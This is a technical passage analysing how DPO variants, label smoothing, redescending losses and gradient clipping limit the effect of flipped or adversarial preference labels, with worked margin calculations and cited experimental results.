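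The top rows of the table also show that rDPO's fitted margin has no upper limit unless the minority's share of the labels exceeds the assumed error rate. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ the assumed error rate is one label in ten, so if nine labels favour A and one favours B, the combined loss equals the DPO loss for a unanimous vote for A.

### A comparison with one label

Ten labels on one comparison are a luxury. An active selector usually buys one and moves on, and a label that is alone in its direction counts as unanimous. Setting $q=1$ in the formula gives $p=a$. Under cDPO the margin stops at

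$$\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon},$$

which is 2.2 at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 0.85 at $\varepsilon=0.3$. Beyond that point the smoothed part of the loss pulls the margin back. Under DPO the margin keeps growing, though the push fades as it does. Under rDPO the push never fades below $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so the loss falls towards minus infinity. At $\varepsilon=0.4$ the push lies between 2 and 3 whatever the margin, while DPO's can never exceed 1.

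A penalty $\lambda$ on distance from the reference makes all three margins finite. With $\beta=1$, a feature difference of length 1 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, reversing an isolated label moves the fitted margin by these amounts:

| Penalty | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.01 | 6.7 | 4.0 | 25 |
| none | no limit | 4.4 | no limit |

So cDPO provides a ceiling here that DPO lacks, which matters most when the penalty is weak. But without a penalty, a false label still moves the model's estimated probability for the better response from 90% to 10%.

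The ceiling can protect the model's output if the reference model was already right. The margin measures change from the reference, and a margin of $z$ shifts the gap between the two log-probabilities by $z/\beta$. Suppose the reference gives the better response a log-probability 15 higher, and $\beta=0.1$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, one false label can shift the gap by 22, which makes the worse response more probable. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the largest possible shift is 13.9, so the better response remains more probable. But the same 13.9 limit applies to honest labels, so if the reference favored the worse response by 15, no number of honest labels on that comparison could correct it.

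### What the guarantee for rDPO covers

The theorem of Chowdhury and colleagues concerns the average error in the parameters and not the effect of any one label. For a log-linear policy with $d$ parameters and $n$ comparisons, the distance between the trained parameters and the optimal ones is, with high probability, at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\,\beta\,(1-2\varepsilon)}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

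where $\gamma$ is the smallest slope the sigmoid can have within the allowed range of margins. Compared with clean data, random flips multiply the error by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ and the number of comparisons needed by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. At a flip rate of 10% a developer needs 1.6 times as many comparisons, and at 40% the factor is 25.

The proof assumes that labels flip at random at a known rate and that the parameters are bounded. To turn its bound on the parameters into a bound on reward, Chowdhury and colleagues also assume that the responses come from the starting model and that these responses vary in every feature direction. Active selection replaces that random sample with a chosen one. In a live loop, it also makes later comparisons depend on earlier labels, which the proof does not account for.

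The distance in the theorem also weights each direction by its share of the data, so sparse directions count for little. In the earlier dataset, with 95 labels in one direction and 5 in the other, a distance of 0.1 could mean an error of 0.10 in the first direction or 0.45 in the second. Bounding the ordinary distance requires dividing the theorem's bound by the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of the average $vv^\top$, which is small exactly when some direction has few labels.

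The 2024 experiments that accompanied the theorem favoured rDPO. In the first, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, an early language model from OpenAI, to continue IMDb film reviews in a positive tone. They took the true preferences from a sentiment classifier and reversed 40% of the 10,000 training labels at random. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for cDPO and 0.99 for rDPO, the same as for DPO trained on clean labels. When they trained a separate reward model first, smoothing did help, raising the average reward from 0.78 to 0.87, but the unbiased correction raised it to 0.94.

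The second experiment used Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue (HH-RLHF) with no added flips. Chowdhury and colleagues tried four values of $\varepsilon$ and kept the best, 0.1. They measured how much each method raised the model's win rate against the responses annotators preferred. With Llama-2-7B, the improvement was 46% for DPO, 39% for cDPO and 51% for rDPO.

Later comparisons have been less favorable to rDPO. Fujisawa and colleagues reversed 40% of the labels at random in OASST1, a multilingual dialogue dataset, and trained two newer models of 8 and 12 billion parameters. The smaller model's win rate was 58.0% with DPO and 57.4% with rDPO, and the larger model's was 60.2% and 59.9%. rDPO gave no improvement even though it was designed for random flips like these. One possible reason is that a large model can fit almost every comparison separately. Each label would then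 behave like an isolated one, and under rDPO its push on the model never falls to zero.

The IMDb experiment also left out near-ties, which are of most interest here because many selectors would choose them first. To get clean labels, Chowdhury and colleagues kept only pairs whose true rewards differed by more than 0.1.

### Positive and negative smoothing

In *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020) reported that smoothing improved robustness to wrong labels on image and tabular data, and connected it to the loss corrections that statisticians use against noise. They also observed that smoothing is equivalent to injecting random noise into the labels, which would seem to make the problem worse. Likewise, in the preference example, random flips at rate $\varepsilon$ multiply the average push at a tie by $1-2\varepsilon$, and cDPO multiplies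 it by the same factor again.

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, put both approaches on one scale. They replace the label by a mixture of itself, with weight $1-r$, and an even split between the classes, with weight $r$, and allow $r$ to be negative. With two classes, cDPO is the case $r=2\varepsilon$, and rDPO is the case $r=-2\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$. If $r^*$ is the smoothing that works best on clean labels and $e$ is the flip rate, the best smoothing on noisy labels is

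$$r_{\text{opt}}=\frac{r^*-2e}{1-2e}.$$

Suppose the best smoothing rate on clean data is $r^*=0.4$. The best rate is then 0.25 when 10% of labels are flipped, and −0.5 when 30% are. Random flips already smooth the labels, so the developer needs to add only a little smoothing when flips are rare, and has to remove some when they are common. If smoothing has no benefit on clean data, the best rate is negative whenever the labels are noisy, and the formula gives rDPO.

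Their results fit this pattern in some cases but not all. On Splice, a small dataset of DNA sequences, strong positive smoothing ($r=0.8$) gave 98.0% accuracy with clean labels, against 94.3% for strong negative smoothing ($r=-8$). With 40% of labels flipped, negative smoothing did better, at 84.5% against 76.0%. But positive smoothing still did best on one version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, where 20% of labels were wrong and some classes were confused more than others. Negative smoothing also tended to get stuck during training on the larger datasets, so Wei and colleagues sometimes trained with the ordinary loss first.

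Too negative a value can drive the loss far below zero. On another small dataset with a flip rate of 10%, the correct setting gave an average loss of 0.20, close to the 0.18 of ordinary training on clean labels. The setting for a flip rate of 30% gave −61,893, because the overcorrected loss has no lower limit on some examples, as with the isolated label under rDPO. A developer who overestimates the flip rate runs the same risk with preferences.

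### Near-ties and a flip rate that varies

Selecting near-ties can break the assumption of a constant flip rate even if every annotator is honest. Im and Li study a second kind of noise, in which an annotator prefers the better response with probability $\sigma(\Delta/\omega)$, where $\Delta$ is the true difference in reward. At $\omega=1$ this is the Bradley-Terry model, and at larger values annotators are worse at telling the responses apart. The equivalent random flip rate is the one that would turn the Bradley-Terry probability into the observed one. For $\omega=2$ it is 7% when the rewards differ by 5, 15% when they differ by 3, and 25% when they are nearly equal.

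If a random sample of mostly clear comparisons gives an estimate of $\varepsilon=0.1$, but the right value for the selected near-ties is 0.25, the average push at a tie under rDPO is 63% ($0.5/0.8$) of what clean labels would give. Setting $\varepsilon=0.25$ for the whole dataset would instead overcorrect the clear comparisons. Counting disagreements is no better a way to estimate $\varepsilon$, because honest annotators also disagree. At a reward difference of 0.4, 40% of honest votes are in the minority. A developer who used that 40% as the flip rate would multiply the influence of every label by five.

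One response is to smooth each comparison by a different amount. Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, treat smoothing as a tradeoff between bias and variance. An unsmoothed label gives the right gradient on average, but the gradient varies from one annotator to the next. Smoothing by one half removes this variation along with all the information in the label. If a share $q$ of annotators prefer response A, the smoothing that minimises the expected squared error of the gradient is $2q(1-q)$. This is 0.18 at $q=0.9$ and 0.5 at a tie, which means ignoring a single label when annotators are evenly split.

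Since $q$ is unknown, Huang and colleagues group comparisons by the model's confidence and estimate $q$ in each group as the share of labels that contradict the model. If these estimates are right, the fitted probability for the majority's choice is $1-2q+2q^2$. At six labels out of ten, the margin is 0.08, against 0.41 under DPO, and two flips move it to −0.08. The preference still reverses at the same majority as under DPO, but the reversal hardly changes the model. Honest labels on near-ties hardly change it either, so a developer who selects near-ties has paid for labels that the loss largely discards.

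*Flipping-aware DPO*, the method that *When Human Preferences Flip* introduces, estimates a separate flip rate $\varepsilon_x$ for each comparison. It trains on the probability of the label as reported, errors included:

$$L=-\log\bigl[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,p+\varepsilon_x\,(1-p)\bigr],\qquad p=\sigma(z).$$

A small logistic model predicts $\varepsilon_x$ from the lengths of the two responses, their probabilities under the language model and their implicit rewards. Its inputs include the absolute margin, so it can learn that annotators make more mistakes on near-ties. Training alternates between the two models. At an estimated rate of 0.5 the label has no effect, and above 0.5 the comparison trains the language model against the reported label.

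The weight on a label is

$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon_x)\,p}{(1-2\varepsilon_x)\,p+\varepsilon_x}\,(1-p),$$

which is never greater than DPO's $1-p$ when $\varepsilon_x$ is between 0 and one half. It might seem that a flip must therefore have less influence. At a tie, reversing the label changes the gradient by $(1-2\varepsilon_x)\beta v$, the same reduction as under cDPO. But the curvature falls too, to $(1-2\varepsilon_x)^2$ times DPO's. Without a penalty, the influence of a flip on near-ties is therefore $1/(1-2\varepsilon_x)$ times DPO's, the same amplification as under rDPO.

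With a penalty, the outcome depends on how many labels share the direction. The next table shows how far one flip moves the fitted margin when $\beta=1$, $\lambda=1$, the feature difference has length 1 and the flip rate is 0.4.

| Labels in the direction | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Flipping-aware DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 4.2 | 0.20 |
| 100, evenly split | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

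When a flipped label is isolated, flipping-aware DPO cuts the shift it causes to a quarter of the shift under DPO. The penalty supplies most of the curvature there, so the size of the shift depends mainly on the label's gradient, which is smaller under flipping-aware DPO. A correct isolated label also loses three quarters of its effect. Where labels are plentiful, flipping-aware DPO more than doubles the shift, though the shift is small there anyway.

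The theory behind the method has two parts, and each depends on the other. If the estimated flip rates are accurate, the loss has the same optimum as DPO on clean data. If the language model's preferences are accurate, the flip rates converge to their true values. Neither condition holds at the start of training. A single label also can't distinguish a weak preference from a stronger one obscured by flips. For example, a comparison on which 55% of annotators choose A could have a margin of 0.20 and no flips, or a margin of 0.41 and a flip rate of 25%. The method therefore has to use evidence from other comparisons with similar features.

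When it can do so, it works very well. The experiments flipped labels according to a randomly initialised logistic model of the same kinds of features, reversing those with the highest predicted flip rates. These are the accuracies on clean test comparisons for Pythia-1B, a small open model, trained on the UltraFeedback dataset:

| Labels flipped | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Flipping-aware DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
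| 10% | 61.8% | 62.6% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 56.7% | 56.9% | 71.0% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

Among the constant-rate methods, rDPO was the most accurate with up to 30% flips and the least accurate at 40%, where it did worse than guessing. On Llama-3.1-8B with 40% flips, it again scored slightly below DPO, at 64.0% against 65.0%, while flipping-aware DPO reached 78.9%. Flipping-aware DPO's benefit depended on learning the flip rates early. In one test on another dataset with 20% flips, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 85.0% when the flip model was not trained alone before the language model began training.

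These conditions suited the method. The flips followed a logistic rule, and the flip model was also logistic, although its only inputs in these tests were the response lengths. As in the IMDb experiment, the training data for the UltraFeedback tests excluded pairs with similar scores. If flips are unrelated to the features, the best flip model predicts the same rate for every comparison, and the loss becomes a constant-rate correction with the same optimum as rDPO.

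## Do losses that discount surprising labels protect near-ties?

Label smoothing and unbiased correction rescale the effect of every label by the same factor at a given margin, whether or not the label looks wrong. Other losses use the model's margin as evidence of whether a label is wrong. If the model strongly favours one response and the label favours the other, these losses treat the label as a probable mistake and reduce its effect on the parameters.

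### From a cap to a redescending loss

Huber's estimator caps the effect of a large residual but never removes it. Redescending estimators, also from robust statistics, return the effect to zero as the residual grows. Fujisawa and colleagues apply this idea to preferences. They call a loss redescending if a flipped label's influence tends to zero as the model's reward for the truly better response grows without limit and the label's margin $z$ therefore goes to minus infinity.

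DPO, cDPO and rDPO fail this test because the weight on a contradicted label levels off above zero. Fujisawa and colleagues also class Dr. DPO, a distributionally robust variant, as bounded but not redescending. IPO, a variant with a squared loss, is unbounded.

Their own method, Hölder-DPO, starts from the observation that DPO minimises a Kullback-Leibler divergence between the observed labels and the model's predictions. That divergence involves the logarithm of the model's probability for each label, so a label the model considers nearly impossible costs a great deal. Hölder-DPO replaces the logarithm with a power $\gamma>0$ and minimises

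$$-(1+\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\sigma(z)^{\gamma}\bigr]+\gamma\int\sigma(z)^{1+\gamma}\,ds.$$

The expectation runs over the observed labels, while the integral runs over all possible comparisons $s$ and doesn't depend on what annotators reported. A label's influence therefore comes from the first term. The derivative of $\sigma(z)^\gamma$ with respect to $z$ is $\gamma\,\sigma(z)^\gamma\sigma(-z)$, so apart from constants each label pushes with strength

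$$\sigma(z)^{\gamma}\,\sigma(-z).$$

This is the DPO weight, $\sigma(-z)=1-\sigma(z)$, multiplied by the model's probability for the label raised to the power $\gamma$.

| Margin $z$ | DPO | Hölder-DPO, $\gamma=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.018 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.018 |

Hölder-DPO makes almost no update from a label at a margin of −4, where DPO's update is largest. But Hölder-DPO's own update is largest at a tie, and selecting pairs by smallest margin fills the dataset with near-ties.

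Nobody can compute the integral for a language model, so Fujisawa and colleagues train a slightly different loss that replaces it with an average over the training comparisons. Differentiating this loss gives a weight of $\gamma(1+\gamma)\,\sigma(z)^\gamma\sigma(-z)^2$, which peaks at $z=\ln(\gamma/2)$. At their default of $\gamma=2$, the peak is at a margin of zero, where the weight is 0.375, compared with 0.002 at margins of 4 and −4.

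A loss that discounts surprising labels also gives true and false labels the same weight at the start of training, because every margin is zero. It can weight them differently only after other comparisons have moved the margins, and the direction of that movement depends on the labels.

### One reversed label in three settings

A label's influence depends on curvature as well as on its push, and these losses curve very differently from DPO. The reason is clearest for symmetric losses, which Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, apply to preference training. A loss $\ell$ is symmetric if $\ell(z)+\ell(-z)$ equals a constant $K$. Random flips at rate $\varepsilon$ then turn the expected loss into

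$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-z)=(1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(z)+\varepsilon K,$$

which has the same minimum as the loss on clean labels. Unlike with rDPO, the developer doesn't need to know $\varepsilon$. The sigmoid loss, $\ell(z)=\sigma(-z)$, is one example. Its push is $\sigma(z)\sigma(-z)$, the Hölder-DPO weight at $\gamma=1$. Hölder-DPO as trained at $\gamma=2$ is also symmetric, since its loss on a label and its loss on the reverse always add up to −1.

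When several annotators label the same comparison, opposing labels cancel completely under a symmetric loss, whatever the margin, so only the majority's lead matters. A split of 51 labels to 49 has the same effect as two labels to none, whereas under DPO the 100 labels hold the margin close to zero.

The next table shows how far one reversed label moves the fitted margin, with $\beta=1$, a feature difference of length 1 and a penalty of $\lambda=0.1$.

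| Labels on the comparison before the flip | DPO | Sigmoid loss | Hölder-DPO as trained, $\gamma=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 5, unanimous | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 100, evenly split | 0.04 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

In the middle row, the model has learned a clear preference from four honest labels, and the false label contradicts it. With either redescending loss, the damage is then at most a quarter of what it is under DPO.

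Losses that discount surprising labels give almost no protection when there is only a single label. Nothing contradicts a false label, so training moves the margin until the model predicts it, and the label never becomes surprising. With a weaker penalty of 0.01, the shift is 6.7 under both DPO and the sigmoid loss. The single-label case includes the odd prompt in the construction by Das and colleagues, and any direction in which the selector has collected only one label.

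In the last row, the redescending losses do much worse than DPO. A hundred evenly split labels are good evidence that two responses are about equally good, and DPO uses them that way. Under a symmetric loss these labels cancel out, leaving only the penalty to limit the next label's effect. The sigmoid loss has zero curvature at a tie for the same reason. Even without an adversary, chance would often give one side a lead of ten in a hundred honest labels, and the sigmoid loss would turn that lead into a large margin.

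Nishimori and colleagues prove that minimising a symmetric loss recovers the correct ranking of responses, and that this ranking is enough to improve on the reference model. But symmetric losses can't recover how strong a preference is. Their proof also assumes unlimited data covering every pair of responses, and the same flip rate for every comparison. They note that in practice annotators are more likely to mislabel similar responses, which would put more errors among the near-ties.

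### How much one label can reveal

Could a cleverer loss recognise false labels on near-ties? Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, derive a limit that applies to every method. Let $d$ be the true margin between two responses, and suppose the method knows it exactly. An honest annotator chooses the better response with probability $\sigma(|d|)$, and a flipped label favours it with probability $\sigma(-|d|)$. If a label is as likely to be flipped as honest, the best rule is to call it flipped whenever it favours the worse response. The chance of a mistake is then

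$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}.$$

This is 50% at a tie, 27% at a true margin of 1 and 2% at a true margin of 4. A method that uses an estimated margin instead of the true one can only do worse.

Even odds are pessimistic because most labels are honest. If annotators flip 10% of labels at random, a method that treats every label as honest is wrong only 10% of the time, though it finds no flips. A more useful figure is the chance that a label contradicting the true preference was flipped.

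| True margin | Lowest error rate at even odds | Chance that a contradicting label was flipped, at a flip rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 27% | 23% |
| 4 | 2% | 86% |

At this flip rate, a contradicting label is more likely to be an honest minority vote than a flip when the true margin is below 2.2. Discounting contradictions at these margins therefore removes more honest labels than flipped ones.

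Finding every flip is harder still. Luo and colleagues prove that one label per comparison is enough if every true margin is somewhat larger than the natural logarithm of the number of comparisons, which is 9.2 for 10,000 comparisons. At that margin, about one honest annotator in 10,000 would choose the worse response. If a fixed share of the comparisons have margins below some constant, the chance of finding exactly the flipped labels falls to zero as the dataset grows.

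The limit depends on the true margin, but active selection uses the model's estimate of it. A comparison can be a near-tie for the model just because the model hasn't yet learned about that direction. If the true margin is 4, someone who knew it could spot a false label 98% of the time. A loss can't do this while the model's estimated margin is zero. Labels on related comparisons can correct the estimate by showing which response is better, but they don't help when the comparison is truly a tie.

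Hölder-DPO's theory avoids this problem by assumption. Fujisawa and colleagues suppose that near the correct parameters, the average of $\sigma(z)^\gamma$ over the flipped labels is close to zero. They call this tail contamination, because the errors lie in the tail, where the correct model gives labels negligible probability. With $\gamma=2$, a flipped label contributes 0.0003 to the average if it contradicts a true margin of 4, 0.07 if the true margin is 1, and 0.25 at a tie. The assumption therefore holds only if nearly all the flips fall on clear comparisons. A smallest-margin selector whose model is roughly right violates it, because the flips it collects fall on near-ties.

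Their main test with known rewards also left out close comparisons, because they filtered the IMDb pairs as Chowdhury and colleagues did. When they applied Hölder-DPO to Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset without adding any flips, it estimated that about 25% of the labels were wrong. In many of the examples it marked for removal, both responses gave information in answer to a harmful request. If neither response is acceptable, annotators may disagree without anyone making a mistake. But removing the marked examples raised the win rates of all the methods they tried, so the labels may still have been poor training data.

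### Discarding, reweighting and reversing labels

Dr. DPO changes how the losses are averaged over a batch of comparisons. It minimises

$$-\beta'\log\mathbb{E}\bigl[\sigma(z)^{1/\beta'}\bigr],$$

where $\beta'$ sets how strongly it favours labels the model already finds plausible. Differentiating this shows that each DPO push is multiplied by $\sigma(z)^{1/\beta'}$ and divided by the average of that quantity over the batch. If the rest of the batch keeps the average up, the weight on a strongly contradicted label does fade to zero, much as it does under Hölder-DPO. This conflicts with the classification by Fujisawa and colleagues, who report a limit equal to DPO's. Their result does hold for a batch containing only one comparison, because the two factors then cancel and Dr. DPO becomes DPO.

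Nishimori and colleagues describe Robust Preference Optimization (ROPO) as adding the sigmoid loss to the DPO loss. The size of the combined gradient with respect to the margin $z$ is a weighted sum of $\sigma(-z)$ and $\sigma(z)\sigma(-z)$, so it falls at very negative margins but stays above zero. ROPO also filters out suspect comparisons during training, but Luo and colleagues point out that it can't reverse their labels.

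PLC-DPO (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) does reverse labels. It gives every comparison three weights, one each for the label being clean, the label being flipped and the pair being a tie. The weights are based on the margin, after subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation. High values count as evidence for a clean label, low values for a flipped one and values near zero for a tie. The loss then mixes ordinary DPO, DPO on the reversed label and a term that pulls the margin towards zero.

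Subtracting the average margin can make near-ties look mislabeled. As training proceeds, most margins become positive, and so does their average. A comparison on which the model is still undecided has a margin near zero, which is then below average. PLC-DPO counts that as evidence that the label was flipped, even though the model doesn't favor the opposite label.

Luo and colleagues' RW-DPO uses the same formula as flipping-aware DPO, but gives each comparison its own reliability $w=1-\varepsilon_x$ instead of using a shared model of the flip rate. As before, a label at $w=\tfrac12$ has no effect, and a weight below $\tfrac12$ reverses it. A penalty on $-\log w$ keeps most weights at exactly 1. Only comparisons whose labels disagree with the model by more than a chosen cutoff get a weight below 1.

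In the language-model experiments that cutoff was 0.85 robust standard deviations, so every near-tie kept its full weight and trained as in plain DPO. Luo and colleagues also chose settings that kept every weight at about 0.54 or higher, so RW-DPO removed most of a suspect label's effect but never reversed it.

Both PLC-DPO and RW-DPO begin with a warm-up of ordinary DPO, by default the first 7% of training, because the margins at the start carry no information. The first fifth of training accounted for only 1.9% of PLC-DPO's total correction. When Cho and colleagues removed the warm-up and a related rule that limits uncertain corrections, the average win rate against DPO fell from 59.0% to 48.9%.

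The warm-up helps only if the false labels don't mislead it. Luo and colleagues give an example in which they do. An adversary picks a wrong preference direction and reverses every true label that disagrees with it. All the labels then agree with the wrong direction, so DPO learns it, and RW-DPO, starting from there, stays near it. This can happen even when only a minority of the labels are reversed.

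### Results with random flips

The most informative language-model comparison is by Luo and colleagues, because it measures both answer quality and where the corrections fall. They took 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, reversed up to 30% of the labels at random, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for two epochs with three random seeds. A separate reward model then compared its answers on 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained with DPO on the original labels. A win rate of 50% means the two models did equally well.

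| Labels flipped | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | – | – | 53.8% | 52.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 43.9% | 49.4% | 53.7% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 36.6% | 46.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 29.9% | 40.0% | 54.0% | 55.1% |

With 30% of labels flipped, PLC-DPO and RW-DPO gained about 20 percentage points over DPO and also beat DPO trained on unflipped labels. rDPO gained 5.5 points, although Luo and colleagues gave it the true flip rate.

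The two methods mostly failed to identify the false labels. RW-DPO reduced the weight of about 30% of the flipped labels and 11 to 13% of the others. At a flip rate of 10%, only 24% of the labels it down-weighted had been flipped. When Luo and colleagues recomputed PLC-DPO's weights from the final model, its correction was spread evenly over true and false labels. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels were flipped, so some of the gain must come from something other than identifying flips, such as weaker training on labels that are hard to fit.

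Cho and colleagues found better targeting when they added up the weights over all of training. With 20% of labels reversed, PLC-DPO gave an average flip weight of 0.47 to the false labels and 0.20 to the rest. Luo and colleagues measured the final model, which may already have learned many of the false labels, so that its margins no longer contradicted them.

RW-DPO and PLC-DPO produced better answers than DPO but ranked responses less accurately. On clean test comparisons, the models trained with 30% of labels flipped chose the better response 65.3% of the time under DPO, 61.2% under RW-DPO and 61.0% under PLC-DPO. This is a drawback for active selection, because most selectors use the model's margins to choose which comparisons to label next.

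Losses that discount surprising labels did better in other experiments too. Nishimori and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 20,000 comparisons from each of two datasets, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, and reversed up to 40% of the labels. At the highest rate, the sigmoid loss won 82.1% of comparisons with reference answers on HH-RLHF, against 79.6% for DPO, and 60.7% on UltraFeedback, against 55.5%. ROPO's loss, without its filtering step, scored between the two on both datasets. The sigmoid loss also beat DPO when they reversed no labels.

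In the OASST1 test by Fujisawa and colleagues, Hölder-DPO reached 63.1% on the smaller model and Dr. DPO reached 60.6%, while rDPO did not improve on DPO's 58.0%. On the IMDb task at the same flip rate, 93% of the labels that Hölder-DPO marked as wrong were wrong, although it estimated the flip rate at 24%.

Cho and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, covering 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. PLC-DPO had the highest average win rate against DPO, at 60.5%, ahead of rDPO at 55.5%. In a separate test with 30% of labels reversed, PLC-DPO scored 61.9% on the Vicuna benchmark, ROPO 56.9% and Dr. DPO 33.8%. Vicuna has only 80 prompts, and PLC-DPO's result varied by about seven points between random seeds, so the gap to ROPO could be chance.

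These experiments drew their comparisons from existing datasets and didn't select them for small margins. In the experiment closest to a test on near-ties, Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs that had received equal scores. PLC-DPO's lead over DPO trained on the same data grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points. The tie term reduces the damage from arbitrary labels, but it also weakens honest labels on close comparisons. It responds only slightly to real ties. On MultiPref, the average tie weight was 0.08 when annotators agreed unanimously and 0.10 when most declared a tie.

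### Confident errors and repeated labels

One argument for these methods is that confident errors damage DPO most during training. A careless click on an easy comparison has nearly the maximum weight in the gradient at every step, and discounting can remove that influence. Luo and colleagues simulated flips only on comparisons whose true margin exceeded a threshold. RW-DPO marked 70% of the flipped labels at a threshold of 1.5 and 98% at 4.5, while marking at most about 1% of the clean labels.

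A false label on a true tie does little harm to that comparison, since neither response is better, but it can affect other comparisons whose responses share the same features. In the South African example, reversing one label lowered the weight on caution by 2.0, which would affect every comparison where caution matters.

The detection limit applies to one label per comparison, and repeated labels relax it. Suppose the interface displayed two responses in the wrong order, so that every label on that comparison is reversed. If reversed and correct labels are equally likely beforehand, the lowest achievable error rate in detecting the reversal at a true margin of 1 is 27% with one label, 12% with five independent annotators, and 7% with nine. At an exact tie, it stays at 50% regardless of the number of annotators.

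If an adversary controls only one of the five annotators, the other four can outvote the false label when the preference is clear. In the earlier example, collecting five labels per comparison instead of one reduced the shift from 3.3 to 1.6 under DPO and from 2.9 to 0.2 under Hölder-DPO, so discounting and repetition work well together. But a developer with money for 10,000 labels can then cover only 2,000 comparisons, which gives up much of the saving expected from active selection.

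## What do gradient clipping and trimming guarantee?

Gradient clipping limits how much any one comparison can change the model in a single training step, and trimming leaves out the comparisons that could do the most damage if their labels were false. Neither method requires knowing which labels are false, so the limits apply to labels flipped deliberately as well as those flipped at random.

### Clipping a batch and clipping each comparison

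To clip a gradient $g$ at a threshold $C$, a developer shortens it to length $C$ if it is longer and otherwise leaves it alone:

$$\operatorname{clip}_C(g)=g\cdot\min\Bigl(1,\ \frac{C}{\lVert g\rVert}\Bigr).$$

Developers usually clip the average gradient of a whole batch, to stop an occasional huge step from derailing training. This scales every comparison's gradient by the same factor, so a false label keeps its share of the update. If the batch is the entire dataset, clipping doesn't change where training ends, because the total gradient is zero there and a zero gradient needs no clipping. Given enough steps, a flipped label moves the trained parameters exactly as far as it would without clipping. With small random batches, the end point can shift because clipping affects some batches more than others.

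The alternative is to clip each comparison's gradient to length at most $C$ before averaging. The clipped gradient stays within this limit before and after flipping its label, so the flip changes the summed gradient by at most $2C$. This holds for any model and any adversary.

For log-linear DPO, clipping's guarantee adds less than it seems to, because the gradient $-\beta(1-\sigma(z))\,v$ is always shorter than $\beta\lVert v\rVert$. Flipping the label changes the gradient by exactly $\beta\lVert v\rVert$. A cap of $C$ on the gradient's length can therefore take effect only if the feature difference $v$ is longer than $C/\beta$, or $2C/\beta$ at a tie. In the South African comparison, $\beta\lVert v\rVert$ is 0.063. A cap of 0.03 would leave the original label's gradient at 0.025 and shorten the reversed label's from 0.038 to 0.03, reducing the flip's effect on the gradient by 12%. If the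 developer trains all the layers of a language model, $v$ has no fixed maximum length, so clipping matters more.

### The same cap in two directions

In the dataset with 95 labels in one direction and five in the other, every feature difference has length 1, so a cap treats all the comparisons alike. The next table shows roughly how far flipping one majority label moves the parameter when the labels in each direction are split as evenly as possible, 48 to 47 and three to two.

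| Cap on each gradient | Penalty $\lambda$ | Shift with 95 labels | Shift with 5 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or at least 0.6 | None | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | None | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| None, or at least 0.6 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A cap of 0.6 or more never takes effect here, so flipping a label changes the gradient equally in both directions and still moves the parameter 19 times as far in the sparse direction.

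Lowering the cap to 0.2 makes the shifts larger. Under plain DPO, as the parameter moves towards the majority's side, the majority's labels push less and the minority's push more, so 95 almost evenly split labels keep it near zero. With a cap of 0.2, every label pushes with strength 0.2 at all margins between −1.39 and 1.39, so the data don't pull the parameter back within that range. A majority of one label moves it to 1.41, and reversing one label moves it to −1.41. When a penalty supplies the missing curvature, the low cap slightly reduces the shift in the sparse direction but makes the shift in the well-covered direction ten times larger.

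Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?*, identify the same threshold. They prove that a clipped logistic loss can still estimate probabilities if the cap is at least 0.5, the size of a label's gradient when the two options are tied. With a much smaller cap, the loss is effectively linear, which makes it unsuited to estimating probabilities.

### Why ordinary clipping fails under random flips

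The main result of Menon and colleagues is that clipping doesn't protect even a linear classifier from random label flips. They first consider training on one example at a time, where clipping is equivalent to changing the loss. The logistic loss gets steeper as the model's prediction moves further from the label, and clipping replaces the steep part with a straight line. They call this a Huberised loss, after Huber's treatment of large residuals. Under this loss, a label's gradient stops growing once the prediction is far enough from the label.

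They prove that for any cap there is a dataset that some classifier could label perfectly, but on which random label flips make the classifier that minimizes the clipped loss no better than guessing. The proof uses Long and Servedio's construction of four examples with the same correct label. Their features are $(1,0)$, $(\gamma,5\gamma)$ and, twice, $(\gamma,-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is small. A classifier that uses only the first feature gets all four right. Most of the damage comes from flips at $(1,0)$, the longest feature vector, because they keep the weight on the first feature small. The example at $(\gamma,5\gamma)$ then raises the weight on the second feature until both examples at $(\gamma,-\gamma)$ are misclassified, which makes half the answers wrong.

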